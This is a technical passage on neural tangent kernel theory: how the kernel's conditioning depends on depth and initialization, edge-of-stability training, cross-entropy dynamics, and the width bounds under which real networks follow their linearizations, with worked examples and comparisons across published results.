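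Mini-batch training uses the same kernel but applies it to only some of the errors at each step. Suppose each step uses b of the n examples, chosen at random, and scales their gradient by n/b. The residual is then multiplied by I - η(n/b)KS_k, where S_k is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen examples and zeros for the rest. The average of S_k is (b/n)I, so the residual after k steps, averaged over all choices of batches, is exactly (I - ηK)^k times the initial residual. A single run fluctuates around this average and mixes the eigen-directions, because KS_k has different eigenvectors from K. The fluctuations vanish at a perfect fit, where every example's gradient is zero.

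Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network on all of CIFAR-10 with momentum of 0.9 and batches of eight images, and trained its linearized model in the same way. The outputs of the two models stayed close throughout training.

### How depth and initialization change κ

The number of steps depends on κ, and the network's depth and initial weights can change κ by orders of magnitude. In a very wide network, these effects depend on a quantity χ_1, which is set by the variances of the initial weights and biases. Each layer multiplies a small squared difference between two inputs by about χ_1. In deeper layers, all inputs therefore look increasingly alike if χ_1 < 1 (the ordered phase), while similar inputs become less alike if χ_1 > 1 (the chaotic phase). The boundary, χ_1 = 1, is called the critical line or the edge of chaos.

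Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, derive what happens to the kernel matrix as depth grows. All its diagonal entries approach one value p, and all its off-diagonal entries another value q. Such a matrix has the eigenvalue p + (n - 1)q for equal errors on all examples and p - q for every other direction, so

κ = 1 + nq/(p - q).

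In the ordered phase, q approaches p and κ grows exponentially with depth. With χ_1 = 0.9, going from 50 to 100 layers raises κ about a hundredfold. In the chaotic phase, p grows exponentially while q stays bounded, so κ approaches 1. On the critical line, q/p approaches 1/3 for tanh and 1/4 for ReLU, so κ approaches (n + 2)/2 and (n + 3)/3 respectively. For two distinct inputs to a deep ReLU network, κ therefore approaches 5/3, even if the inputs are only 10° apart.

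A well-conditioned kernel matrix can still give poor predictions. In the chaotic phase, the kernel between a new input and the training inputs becomes negligible relative to the diagonal, so training hardly affects the outputs on new inputs. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, the networks reached perfect training accuracy but only chance-level test accuracy, about 10%. Averaging over d image positions before the output improved generalization, but multiplied κ by about d in the ordered phase and on the critical line.

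They also tested the stability limit in ten-layer networks, using learning rates of ρ times 2/λ_max. They report that training failed when ρ exceeded 2, "as predicted", but by their own definition the predicted limit is ρ = 1. The factor of two could come from a different convention for the loss, or from real networks training stably at step sizes that would make a fixed-kernel model diverge.

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, compared the fixed-kernel prediction with ordinary training on MNIST. The table shows test accuracy for fully connected ReLU networks. The kernel predictions used 10,000 training images.

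| Layers | Fixed kernel, edge of chaos | Ordinary training, edge of chaos | Fixed kernel, ordered phase | Ordinary training, ordered phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 97.6% | chance | chance |
| 300 | chance | 98.1% | chance | chance |

Hayou and colleagues prove that on the edge of chaos the kernel, divided by depth, approaches its uninformative limit at the rate log(L)/L for L layers, compared with an exponential rate elsewhere. This slower rate explains why the fixed kernel still works at 30 layers. Its eventual failure is more likely to happen because the kernel becomes almost the same for every pair of different images, which leaves little information for predicting new ones. Hayou and colleagues attribute the failure to the kernel matrix becoming singular, but their limit on the edge of chaos is invertible because its diagonal values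 are larger than its off-diagonal ones. For 10,000 images, κ would approach about 3,300, which is low enough to solve the equations.

The two papers conflict more directly on the chaotic phase. Hayou and colleagues conclude that training with the fixed kernel is impossible there too, but their proposition covers only pairs of different inputs. Xiao and colleagues found that the diagonal of the kernel matrix grows, which keeps the matrix well conditioned, so the network can train but fails to generalize. The experiments in the table include no chaotic initialization, so they do not test this.

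Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, approach an uninformative limit slowly for any weight variance. The fixed kernel of an ordinary residual network still failed on MNIST at 30 layers. Dividing the contribution of layer l by √l raised accuracy to 97% at that depth, but this version also failed at 300 layers.

These limits take the width to infinity before the depth. At finite width, *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks in the chaotic phase follow the theory only if the depth-to-width ratio is close to zero. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, show that the type of random weights also matters. For activation functions such as sine and tanh, they study a single critical point where the differences between inputs survive to any depth. The kernel matrix there becomes proportional to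 the correlation matrix of the network's outputs, so κ depends on the data instead of approaching a universal value.

For a network of width N with L layers and k outputs, the spread of the eigenvalues within the k-by-k block of the kernel for one pair of inputs grows with depth as √(kL/N) if the weights are independent Gaussians, and shrinks as √(k/(NL)) if the weight matrices are orthogonal. For 10 outputs, 100 layers and a width of 1,000, these expressions are 1 and 0.01, up to constant factors. Measurements on sine networks up to 1,024 layers deep matched both calculated scalings. In networks of width 256, the spectrum of the full kernel matrix for 256 inputs stayed stable up to 256 layers with orthogonal weights, but fluctuated strongly with Gaussian weights.

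### Training at the stability limit

A fixed kernel predicts divergence as soon as η exceeds 2/λ_max. Real networks often train at this limit without diverging. Researchers usually describe the effect through the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Cai and colleagues write the Hessian as

JᵀJ + Σ_i r_i ∇²f(x_i).

The first term has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K. The second term is zero for a linearized model and small when the errors are small, so in either case the sharpness is close to λ_max.

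*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that when training uses all the data at every step, the sharpness typically rises until it reaches 2/η. The loss then oscillates but keeps falling over longer periods, while the sharpness hovers near 2/η. Lowering the step size makes the sharpness rise again immediately, until it reaches the new, higher limit. The step size thus constrains the kernel's largest eigenvalue.

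The two-weight network, whose kernel is K = a² + b², shows how this can happen. Gradient flow leaves a² - b² unchanged, but a step of size η multiplies it by 1 - η²r², where r is the error. Large errors therefore make the two weights more equal in size, which lowers the value of K at a perfect fit. If training starts at a = 3.5 and b = 0.6 with a target of 2, the output is 2.1 and K is 12.6. Steps of size 0.2 are stable only if K is below 10, so with a fixed kernel the error would grow from 0.1 to about 83 in 16 steps. In the actual network, the error alternates in sign and grows to 2.3 by step 9, but by step 16 it is below 0.01, and K settles at about 7.0.

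This escape requires a flatter solution to exist. When training starts at a = b = 1 with η = 0.6, K is initially below the stability limit of 3.33, but every perfect fit has K of at least 4. The output ends up alternating between about 1.07 and 2.60.

In large networks, the sharpness usually stays near the limit. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) summarizes Damian and colleagues' explanation. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction, and higher-order terms in the loss turn this oscillation into a slow drift toward lower sharpness. When the sharpness falls below the limit, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness can rise again. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that in simple models such as matrix factorization,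 the sharpness often ends well below the limit, as it does in the two-weight network here. They construct a simple function for which the sharpness ends just below the limit, and prove why this happens.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises during training only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and if the effective learning rate leaves room for it to increase. If it starts too high, it can fall quickly instead.

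Other optimizers have modified versions of this limit. According to *The Road Taken* (2026), the known versions all have the form ηSΓ ≤ 2, where S is the sharpness after preconditioning and Γ accounts for momentum. For a linearized model, S is the largest eigenvalue of JPJᵀ, and the momentum rule above gives Γ = 1/(1 + β).

Gradient flow cannot reproduce any of this behavior, because its path does not depend on η. *Edge Flow* (2026) therefore proposes a different continuous-time model that reproduces the loss spikes and oscillating sharpness of gradient descent. The fixed-kernel solution can still describe training before the network reaches the limit, if the kernel has changed little by then.

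## Cross-entropy and other losses

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. The tangent kernel does not depend on the loss, so a linearized model keeps the same constant K, but its outputs follow a different equation. Let C(u) be any differentiable loss, written as a function of the n training outputs, and let ∇C(u) be the vector of its derivatives with respect to those outputs. The parameter gradient is then Jᵀ∇C(u), and the three steps of the first section give

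du/dt = -K ∇C(u).

For squared loss, ∇C(u) is the residual u - y. If K is invertible, the equation is linear only when C is quadratic, so a matrix exponential does not solve it for most losses. Lee and colleagues found no closed form for cross-entropy and integrated the equation numerically.

The speed at which the loss falls still depends on the kernel. It equals ∇CᵀK∇C, which lies between λ_min‖∇C‖² and λ_max‖∇C‖². Doubling K makes the outputs follow the same path twice as fast, as with squared loss.

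### Logistic loss on one example

With two classes and one output, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss. Write the label y as +1 or -1 and define the margin z = yu, which is positive when the output has the right sign. The network gives the correct class the probability 1/(1 + e^(-z)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, ln(1 + e^(-z)). For a single example, K is a number and the margin obeys

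dz/dt = K/(1 + e^z).

Multiplying by 1 + e^z and integrating gives

z + e^z = Kt + constant.

Once the margin z is large, e^z is close to Kt, so z grows like ln(Kt) and the loss, about e^(-z), falls like 1/(Kt). The table shows the case K = 1 with an output that starts at 0.

| Time t | Margin z | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.496 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.0010 |

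Each tenfold reduction in the loss eventually takes ten times as long as the one before. Under squared loss with the same kernel and an initial error of 1, the loss would be about 10⁻⁹ at t = 10. The difference comes from the factor 1/(1 + e^z), the probability given to the wrong class. As this probability shrinks, the margin grows more slowly. Despite the slow decline in the loss, the classification here is correct as soon as training starts, because the margin is positive from then on.

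### How the eigen-directions interact

With several examples, the component of the outputs along v_i changes at the rate -λ_i v_iᵀ∇C(u). For squared loss, v_iᵀ∇C(u) is the component of the residual along v_i. For logistic loss, it generally depends on every output, so a change in the outputs along one eigenvector affects how fast they change along the others.

Take the kernel matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) again, and give both examples the label +1. Let a be the average of the two outputs and δ half their difference, with a = 0 at the start and δ small. To first order in δ,

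da/dt = 3/(1 + e^a) and dδ/dt = -δ e^a/(1 + e^a)².

Under squared loss, δ would decay as e^(-t) whatever the average did. Here its relative rate of decay is ¼ at the start and falls toward zero as a grows. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives

δ(t) = δ(0) (2/(1 + e^a))^(1/3).

At t = 100, a is about 5.7 and 19% of the difference remains. The fast direction has made both outputs correct, so there is almost no gradient left to change the slow direction.

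This interaction can stop a network from learning useful features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyzes linearized networks trained on cross-entropy with a penalty on the size of the weights. It defines features as the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix after each entry K_ij is multiplied by the two labels y_i y_j, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. When two features are weakly coupled and unequal in strength, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Features are not coupled if they all have equal strength or if each belongs to a single example.

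In an experiment from the same paper, a two-layer ReLU network learned to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points in the plane. When the classes overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift made a straight boundary possible, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curve.

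Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, describe the late stage of training for any number of examples. They study linear models on data that some setting of the weights classifies perfectly. A linearized network whose outputs start at zero is a linear model with the gradients ∇f(x_i) as its inputs. If K is invertible, it can fit any set of labels. The loss falls as 1/t, as in the one-example case, while the length of the weight vector grows like ln t. The weight vector's direction approaches the direction of the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

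Squared loss on labels of ±1 instead leads to the smallest parameter change that gives every example a margin of exactly 1. Logistic loss can change the parameters in a different direction because it allows easy examples to have larger margins than hard ones. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins produce nearly all of the logistic loss gradient. The direction of the parameter change also converges slowly, with an error that typically shrinks only as 1/ln t, so it can still be changing when the loss is already tiny.

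### Rates near a finite minimum

Exponential decay returns if the loss has a minimum at finite outputs u*. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of C at u*, and let w = u - u* be the remaining distance. Near the minimum ∇C(u) ≈ Hw, so

dw/dt ≈ -KHw.

The local rates are the eigenvalues of KH. This product is usually not symmetric, but its eigenvalues are real because they are the same as those of the symmetric matrix K^(1/2)HK^(1/2). They are positive if K and H are positive definite. For squared loss, H = I, so the rates are the eigenvalues of K.

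Logistic loss has a finite minimum if the target is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 instead of a definite class. For one example with output u, the loss is -pu + ln(1 + e^u). Its minimum is at u = ln(p/(1 - p)), where its second derivative is p(1 - p). If every example has a target of either p or 1 - p, H at the minimum is p(1 - p) times the identity. Near the minimum, the components of the error along the eigenvectors of K then evolve independently again, at the rates p(1 - p)λ_i.

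| Target probability p | Output at the minimum | Local rate for λ = 1 | Time to shrink the remaining distance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.1875 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 465 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.000999 | 4,610 |

As p approaches 1, the minimum moves toward infinity and the local rate goes to zero, which recovers the logarithmic growth above.

*Gradient Starvation* proposes penalizing the squared outputs instead of the weights. This too gives the loss a finite minimum, where all examples have the same margin. H is again a multiple of the identity there, so near the minimum the eigen-directions evolve independently.

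Logistic loss allows larger steps than squared loss because its second derivative never exceeds ¼. The step-size condition of Soudry and colleagues becomes η < 8/λ_max, four times the limit for squared loss.

### Why one-hot labels end the lazy regime

Targets are usually one-hot, giving the correct class probability 1 and every other class probability 0. Cross-entropy then reaches zero only when the outputs are infinite. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) analyzes how this affects the kernel of fully connected and residual ReLU networks.

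In the first case, the smallest eigenvalue of K(t) stays above some positive number c. The loss then falls at a rate of at least c‖∇C‖², so training cannot converge while any output is finite, and every training output goes to plus or minus infinity. A network of fixed size cannot produce unbounded outputs on fixed inputs with bounded parameters, so the parameters also move arbitrarily far from where they started, and training is not lazy.

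The condition on the smallest eigenvalue is necessary. In the earlier hexagon example, a bias-free network has a singular K, and if its outputs start at zero, training on alternating labels never changes them under logistic loss either. Yu and colleagues trained a network with biases and three hidden layers of width 2,000 on the same six points and labels, and its outputs diverged at all six.

Their main theorem is that, for any finite width, the empirical kernel at some time during training differs from the limiting kernel by at least λ_0/(2n²) for some pair of inputs, where λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, the outputs would diverge, and the kernel would grow with them.

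The two-weight network f = abx shows how this growth happens. If the input is 1, the label is +1 and the weights start at a = b = 1, they stay equal, so the output is z = a² and the kernel is K = 2a² = 2z. By t ≈ 20 the output has reached 5 and K has risen from 2 to 10. The linearized model, whose kernel stays at 2, has reached only about 3.7 by then.

Yu and colleagues prove that the gap does not vanish as the width grows, provided that training continues indefinitely. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that NTK theory does not apply to classification. Their lower bound on the gap, λ_0/(2n²), is only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ λ_0 for 10,000 examples, and they accept that wide networks stay close to the limiting kernel early in training. They also trained a network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Its kernel values appeared to grow without limit, but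 Yu and colleagues have not proved this.

How long the fixed kernel remains accurate depends on the network's width. In the linearized model, the parameters move a distance proportional to ln t at late times, so doubling the distance over which the linearization holds roughly squares the time it lasts. Lee and colleagues observed that wider networks departed from their linearizations later. Their networks with two hidden layers of width 2,048 behaved much like the linearized versions when both were trained on MNIST with cross-entropy.

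### Two ways to keep the kernel nearly constant

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either of two changes keeps a wide network close to its linearization for all training time. One adds a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters,

C(u) + ½β‖θ - θ_0‖²,

where β is now the strength of the penalty, not the momentum coefficient of the previous section. The other gives every class a positive target probability. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, does this.

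Both changes make the outputs converge to finite values. With one example and an output that starts at zero, the penalized margin z stops growing where K/(1 + e^z) = βz. For β = 0.01K, this gives z ≈ 3.36 and a probability of 0.966 for the correct class. Reducing β by a factor of 100 raises the margin only to about 7.2.

The theorem has different assumptions in the two cases:

| | With a penalty (β > 0) | Without a penalty (β = 0) |
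|---|---|---|
| Shape of the loss C | convex | positive definite matrix of second derivatives |
| Size of ‖∇C‖ | bounded | ‖∇C‖² between 2μ and 2M times the excess loss |
| Limiting kernel matrix | may be singular | positive definite |
| Targets for cross-entropy | any, including one-hot | every class probability positive |

The excess loss is C minus its lowest possible value, and μ and M are positive constants. The conditions on ‖∇C‖ need to hold only where the loss is no larger than a bound on its initial value. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU. With high probability over the initial weights, the outputs of the network and its linearization then differ by at most a constant times (log m)^c/√m at every time and for every input in a bounded region, where m is the width and c depends only on the architecture.

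When β > 0, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss with respect to the parameters is the sum of a part that is never negative, a part from the network's own curvature that shrinks with width, and β times the identity. In a wide enough network, this sum is at least β/2 in every direction, so the gradient shrinks at least as fast as e^(-βt/2) and the parameters travel only a finite distance. Without a penalty, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(-μλ_min t), which also keeps that distance finite.

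If the loss is not convex, a penalty can trap the outputs far from their targets. Plenk and colleagues give an example that uses the squared error of the predicted probability, with a target of 0.5, K = 1, β = 0.01 and an initial output of 5.5. Training stops at an output of 5.24, where the predicted probability is still above 0.99.

The constants are much less favorable than the rate in m. In the penalized case, the proof's constant grows as 1/β³ for small β, so halving β requires about 64 times the width for the same bound. For label smoothing, the proof's value of μ shrinks exponentially with the total initial loss. With 100 examples, target probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and outputs that start near zero, this μ is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, although the curvature at the minimum is 0.0475. The theorem therefore establishes what happens as the width goes to infinity but gives no usable estimate of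 how wide a network must be.

The experiments are more encouraging. Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even MNIST task with a four-layer network and tracked K(x, x) for three images. With one-hot labels, K(x, x) diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing, it converged, but moved noticeably from its initial value first. With one-hot labels and β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even at a fairly small width. Three diagonal entries are a limited sample of a kernel matrix, but the ordering of the three cases agrees with the theory, which requires a wider network when μ is small.

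These results concern the outputs before the softmax, the function that converts them to probabilities. Plenk and colleagues count the softmax as part of the loss because a nonlinear function on the final output would keep the kernel from becoming constant (see the first section). In their test on a toy problem with three classes, the kernel stayed constant when computed before the softmax but not after it.

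Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the weights' distance from zero, has a different effect. Plenk and colleagues cite Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's result that weight decay drives the output of an infinitely wide network to zero.

### What the penalty does to the rates

For squared loss, the penalized equation has an exact solution. The parameters of the linearized model obey dθ/dt = -Jᵀr - β(θ - θ_0). Multiplying by J and using J(θ - θ_0) = r - r(0) gives

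dr/dt = -(K + βI)r + βr(0).

The matrix K + βI has the same eigenvectors as K, so the eigen-directions remain independent. The component along v_i is

v_iᵀr(t) = [β/(λ_i + β) + λ_i/(λ_i + β) · exp(-(λ_i + β)t)] v_iᵀr(0).

Every rate rises by β, but a fraction β/(λ_i + β) of the initial error along eigenvector i never decays. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, derive the equivalent formula for any input. Training converges to kernel ridge regression on the initial residual, with K + βI in place of K. They also prove that wide networks with smooth activations stay close to this solution. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, had already proposed the penalty for noisy labels, but they assumed that the network stays close to the solution.

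Hu, Li and Yu also propose a method that leads to the same network without a penalty. It gives each training example an extra trainable number b_i, which starts at zero, and adds √β b_i to the output during training. These numbers add βI to the kernel matrix, so the combined output converges to the targets exactly, at rates λ_i + β. The extra numbers account for a share β/(λ_i + β) of the correction and are not used for predictions on new inputs.

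For the two inputs 10° apart, with eigenvalues 0.965 and 0.035, the penalty has these effects:

| β | Rate, slow direction | Time to cover 99% of its path | Error left, slow direction | Error left, fast direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 132 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 102 | 22% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 34 | 74% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.035 | 4.4 | 97% | 51% |

Penalized training appears faster only because its path is shorter. At the start the penalty has no effect, and each component shrinks at the rate λ_i, as before. By time t, penalized training has removed the fraction λ_i ∫₀ᵗ exp(-(λ_i + β)s) ds of the initial error. This is smaller than the unpenalized fraction for every t > 0 and every positive λ_i, so the penalty never improves the fit to the training targets. The penalty also slightly lowers the stability limit on the step size, to 2/(λ_max + β).

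As with early stopping, the poorer fit helps if the slow directions hold mostly noise. On the Kin8nm regression data set, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report a test error of 0.099 for a penalized wide network and 0.788 for an unpenalized one. They also subtracted the penalized network's random initial function, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. But if near-duplicate inputs have accurate targets that differ, the penalty removes a distinction the network should learn.

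## How closely real networks follow the fixed-kernel solution

The exact solution assumes that K stays constant, but a real network's kernel always changes at least slightly during training. The solution's accuracy depends on how far the kernel moves before the errors are gone. Very wide networks fit their data before the kernel has moved much, so the solution describes them well. The proof of this also shows why theorems of this kind require such enormous widths.

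### Why a wide network's kernel barely moves

Du and colleagues base their proof for a two-layer ReLU network, with m hidden units and fixed output weights, on three steps that together look circular. If the smallest eigenvalue of K(t) stays large, the network fits its data quickly. If it fits quickly, the gradients vanish before the weights have moved far. If the weights have hardly moved, K(t) is still close to K(0), so its smallest eigenvalue is still large. The proof assumes that λ_0, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, is positive.

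Start with the step from fast fitting to small movement. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of K(s) has been at least λ_0/2 up to time t. The error then satisfies ‖r(s)‖ ≤ exp(-λ_0 s/2) ‖r(0)‖. Each example contributes at most |r_i|/√m to the gradient for one hidden unit, so that unit's weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖r(s)‖. Integrating over all time bounds the distance it travels by

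R′ = 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ_0 √m).

(The printed bound omits the factor of 2, which does not change the order of the result.) Widening the network makes this distance as small as desired.

Suppose that no weight vector moves farther than some distance R. The entries of K depend on the weights only through which units are active on which inputs. A unit with initial weights w can change between active and inactive on input x_i only if |w·x_i| < R. Since w·x_i is a standard Gaussian variable, this has a probability of at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Each entry of K involves two inputs, so it changes by at most about 1.6R on average. Summed over all n² entries, the change in K is at most about 1.6n²R/δ, except with probability δ. This is below λ_0/4 if R is a small constant times δλ_0/n². The randomness of the initial weights can lower the smallest eigenvalue of K by another λ_0/4, so it remains at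 least λ_0/2.

If the network is wide enough that R′ < R, no weight vector can ever move as far as R. If one did, then until the first moment that happened, all the weight vectors would have moved less than R, so the smallest eigenvalue would have stayed above λ_0/2. But then no vector could have moved farther than R′, which contradicts the assumption that one reached R.

The squared initial error is of order n/δ, so R′ < R holds once the width m is of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴δ³). With probability at least 1 - δ, the error then satisfies

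‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(-λ_0 t) ‖r(0)‖²

at every time t. This exponent is half the fixed-kernel value of 2λ_0, because the proof guarantees only half of λ_0. Allowing the eigenvalue to fall by only 1% would bring the exponent to 1.98λ_0, but the same argument would then need about 640 times the width.

### How wide is wide enough?

For this kernel, λ_0 is at most ½, so 1/λ_0⁴ is at least 16. With 10,000 training images, the required width n⁶/λ_0⁴ is therefore at least 1.6 × 10²⁵, even without the constants and the factor 1/δ³. The networks Arora and colleagues trained on 10,000 images had 10,000 hidden units. If two of the images are 1° apart, λ_0 is at most 0.0029, and the required width grows by a further factor of almost a billion.

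Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random points with random labels. As the theory predicts, fewer units switched between active and inactive in wider networks, and the largest movement of any weight vector was smaller. The wider networks also converged faster. Jacot and colleagues had found that narrow networks were faster, possibly because they trained every layer, which allowed the kernel to grow with the weights. Du and colleagues fixed the output weights and used inputs of length one, so no entry of K could exceed 1.

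*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a version of the proof with explicit constants, checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem covers two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. Both layers train, and the hidden units start in pairs whose outputs cancel, so r(0) = -y. The guaranteed exponent for the squared error is λ_0/2, a quarter of the fixed-kernel value, because the proof allows for losing half of λ_0 to the randomness of the initial weights and half of the remainder to their movement during training.

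For 16 random inputs in eight dimensions, the required width is between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it is between 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. These figures use numerical estimates of λ_0. Almost all of this width is needed to keep the kernel from moving. Fewer than 10⁹ units are needed for the initial kernel to be close enough to its limit. Zhu estimates that a known, sharper bound would reduce the width needed for this by a factor of between 36 and 121, but this would barely change the total.

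Other proofs need much less width, as the following table shows. The table omits constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the depth or the eigenvalues.

| Source | Network | Order of the width | For n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2018) | two layers, ReLU | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* | deep residual, smooth activation | n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
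| *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) | two layers, ReLU | n³ | 10¹² |
| Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* | two layers, ReLU | n² | 10⁸ |
| Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* | deep | √n | 100 |

The rows are not a strict ranking because they rest on different assumptions about the data, the activation function and the initial weights. Du, Lee and colleagues discuss a concurrent result for deep ReLU networks that needs a width of order n³⁰ times the thirtieth power of the depth. They say it cannot be fairly compared with their own n⁴ because the settings differ.

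The smaller widths also come with weaker conclusions about the kernel. Nguyen shows that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays well above zero, but not that K stays close to its initial value. K is a sum of one positive semidefinite matrix per layer, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least that of the output layer's matrix, which holds the dot products of the last hidden layer's activations. It is therefore enough to show that this matrix stays well away from singular, and the other layers' contributions to K can change freely. The result guarantees that the training error goes to zero exponentially, but does not determine the path. For deep networks, Nguyen's bound is of order n³ times the cube of the input dimension or of the other layers' width, whichever is larger. With 784-pixel images, that factor is at least 4.8 × 10⁸.

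A condition on the number of parameters is closer to practice. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's result that gradient descent converges exponentially to a nearby perfect fit if the square root of the number of parameters exceeds n, the number of training examples. For 10,000 color images of CIFAR-10's size, this means more than 10⁸ parameters, or about 33,000 hidden units in a two-layer network. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks, a width that grows like a power of log n can be enough if the aim is only a low classification error.

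The kernel can also become constant when a network's depth grows and its width stays fixed. *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studies networks whose width is the input dimension plus the output dimension plus one. With a special initialization and a learning rate scaled to match, the suitably scaled kernel approaches a limit as the depth grows, and it stays at that limit during training. In this initialization, the first layer multiplies the input by a factor that grows with the depth, the later hidden layers copy the result unchanged, and some units have very large biases. Very deep networks with ordinary initial weights usually fail to train.

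### Comparing networks with their linearizations

Lee and colleagues prove that wide, fully connected networks trained on squared error stay close to their linearized models, which exponentially fast fitting alone would not guarantee. If the limiting kernel matrix is positive definite and the learning rate is below the threshold given in the section on finite steps, the outputs of the network and its linearization differ by at most a constant times 1/√width. This bound holds throughout training for any input of length at most one, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

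The rate comes from the error of a first-order expansion, which is at most half the curvature of the output times the squared distance the parameters have moved. In a wide two-layer network with smooth activations, the full parameter vector moves a Euclidean distance that does not grow with the width m, and the curvature is of order 1/√m, so the error is at most of order 1/√m. Zhu derives the bound this way. Measuring movement by the largest change in any single hidden unit gives the same rate. Zhu argues that the bound fails in that norm because the curvature grows as √m, but Zhu's own theorem limits each unit's movement to order 1/√m, and √m times the square of 1/√m is 1/√m.

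In experiments, the kernel's relative change shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width, faster than the theorem's bound of 1/√width. Lee and colleagues measured this by training ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps and comparing the kernel before and after.

They then compared whole training runs with the formulas. One network, with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, was trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images to tell horses from planes. Its individual outputs, individual weights, and training and test losses closely followed the predictions. The two-layer theorem of Du and colleagues would require a width of at least 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for 256 examples, so its width condition is far from necessary. But this was a favorable case, since the network had about 23 million parameters, or 90,000 for every training image.

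The wide residual network from the section on finite steps also stayed close to its linearization, and it was a harder test. It had 1,024 channels, trained on a much larger dataset, and used convolutions and skip connections, which the theorem does not cover.

For a finite network, the empirical kernel at the start of training predicted the outputs better than the infinite-width kernel did. Random initialization makes the two kernels differ by an amount on the order of 1/√width, while training changes the empirical kernel by only about 1/width. At width 2,048, these amounts are 0.022 and 0.0005, ignoring constants. Most of the error in the infinite-width prediction therefore comes from the difference at initialization, and using the network's own initial kernel removes it.

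Networks followed the fixed-kernel solution less closely when they were narrower or the training set was larger. Lee and colleagues suggest widening the network to compensate for more data. With cross-entropy loss, the gap could grow much larger late in training.

### What is lost when the kernel changes

As the section on the exact solution noted, replacing Kt with the integral of K(s) generally gives the wrong answer when K is a changing matrix. A simple example shows how badly the resulting formula, exp(-∫K(s)ds), can fail. Take two training examples with initial error (0, 1) and two kernel matrices:

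- A has rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), so it corrects only the first example's error.
- B has rows (5, 5) and (5, 5), so it corrects only the part of the error that the two examples share.

Suppose the error starts at (0, 1), and the kernel equals A for one unit of time and then B for another. The first stage changes nothing, because the first example has no error. The second stage multiplies the shared part (½, ½) by e^(-10), leaving approximately (-½, ½), which has length 0.71. In the opposite order, B first produces approximately (-½, ½), and A then removes the first entry, leaving approximately (0, ½), which has length 0.5.

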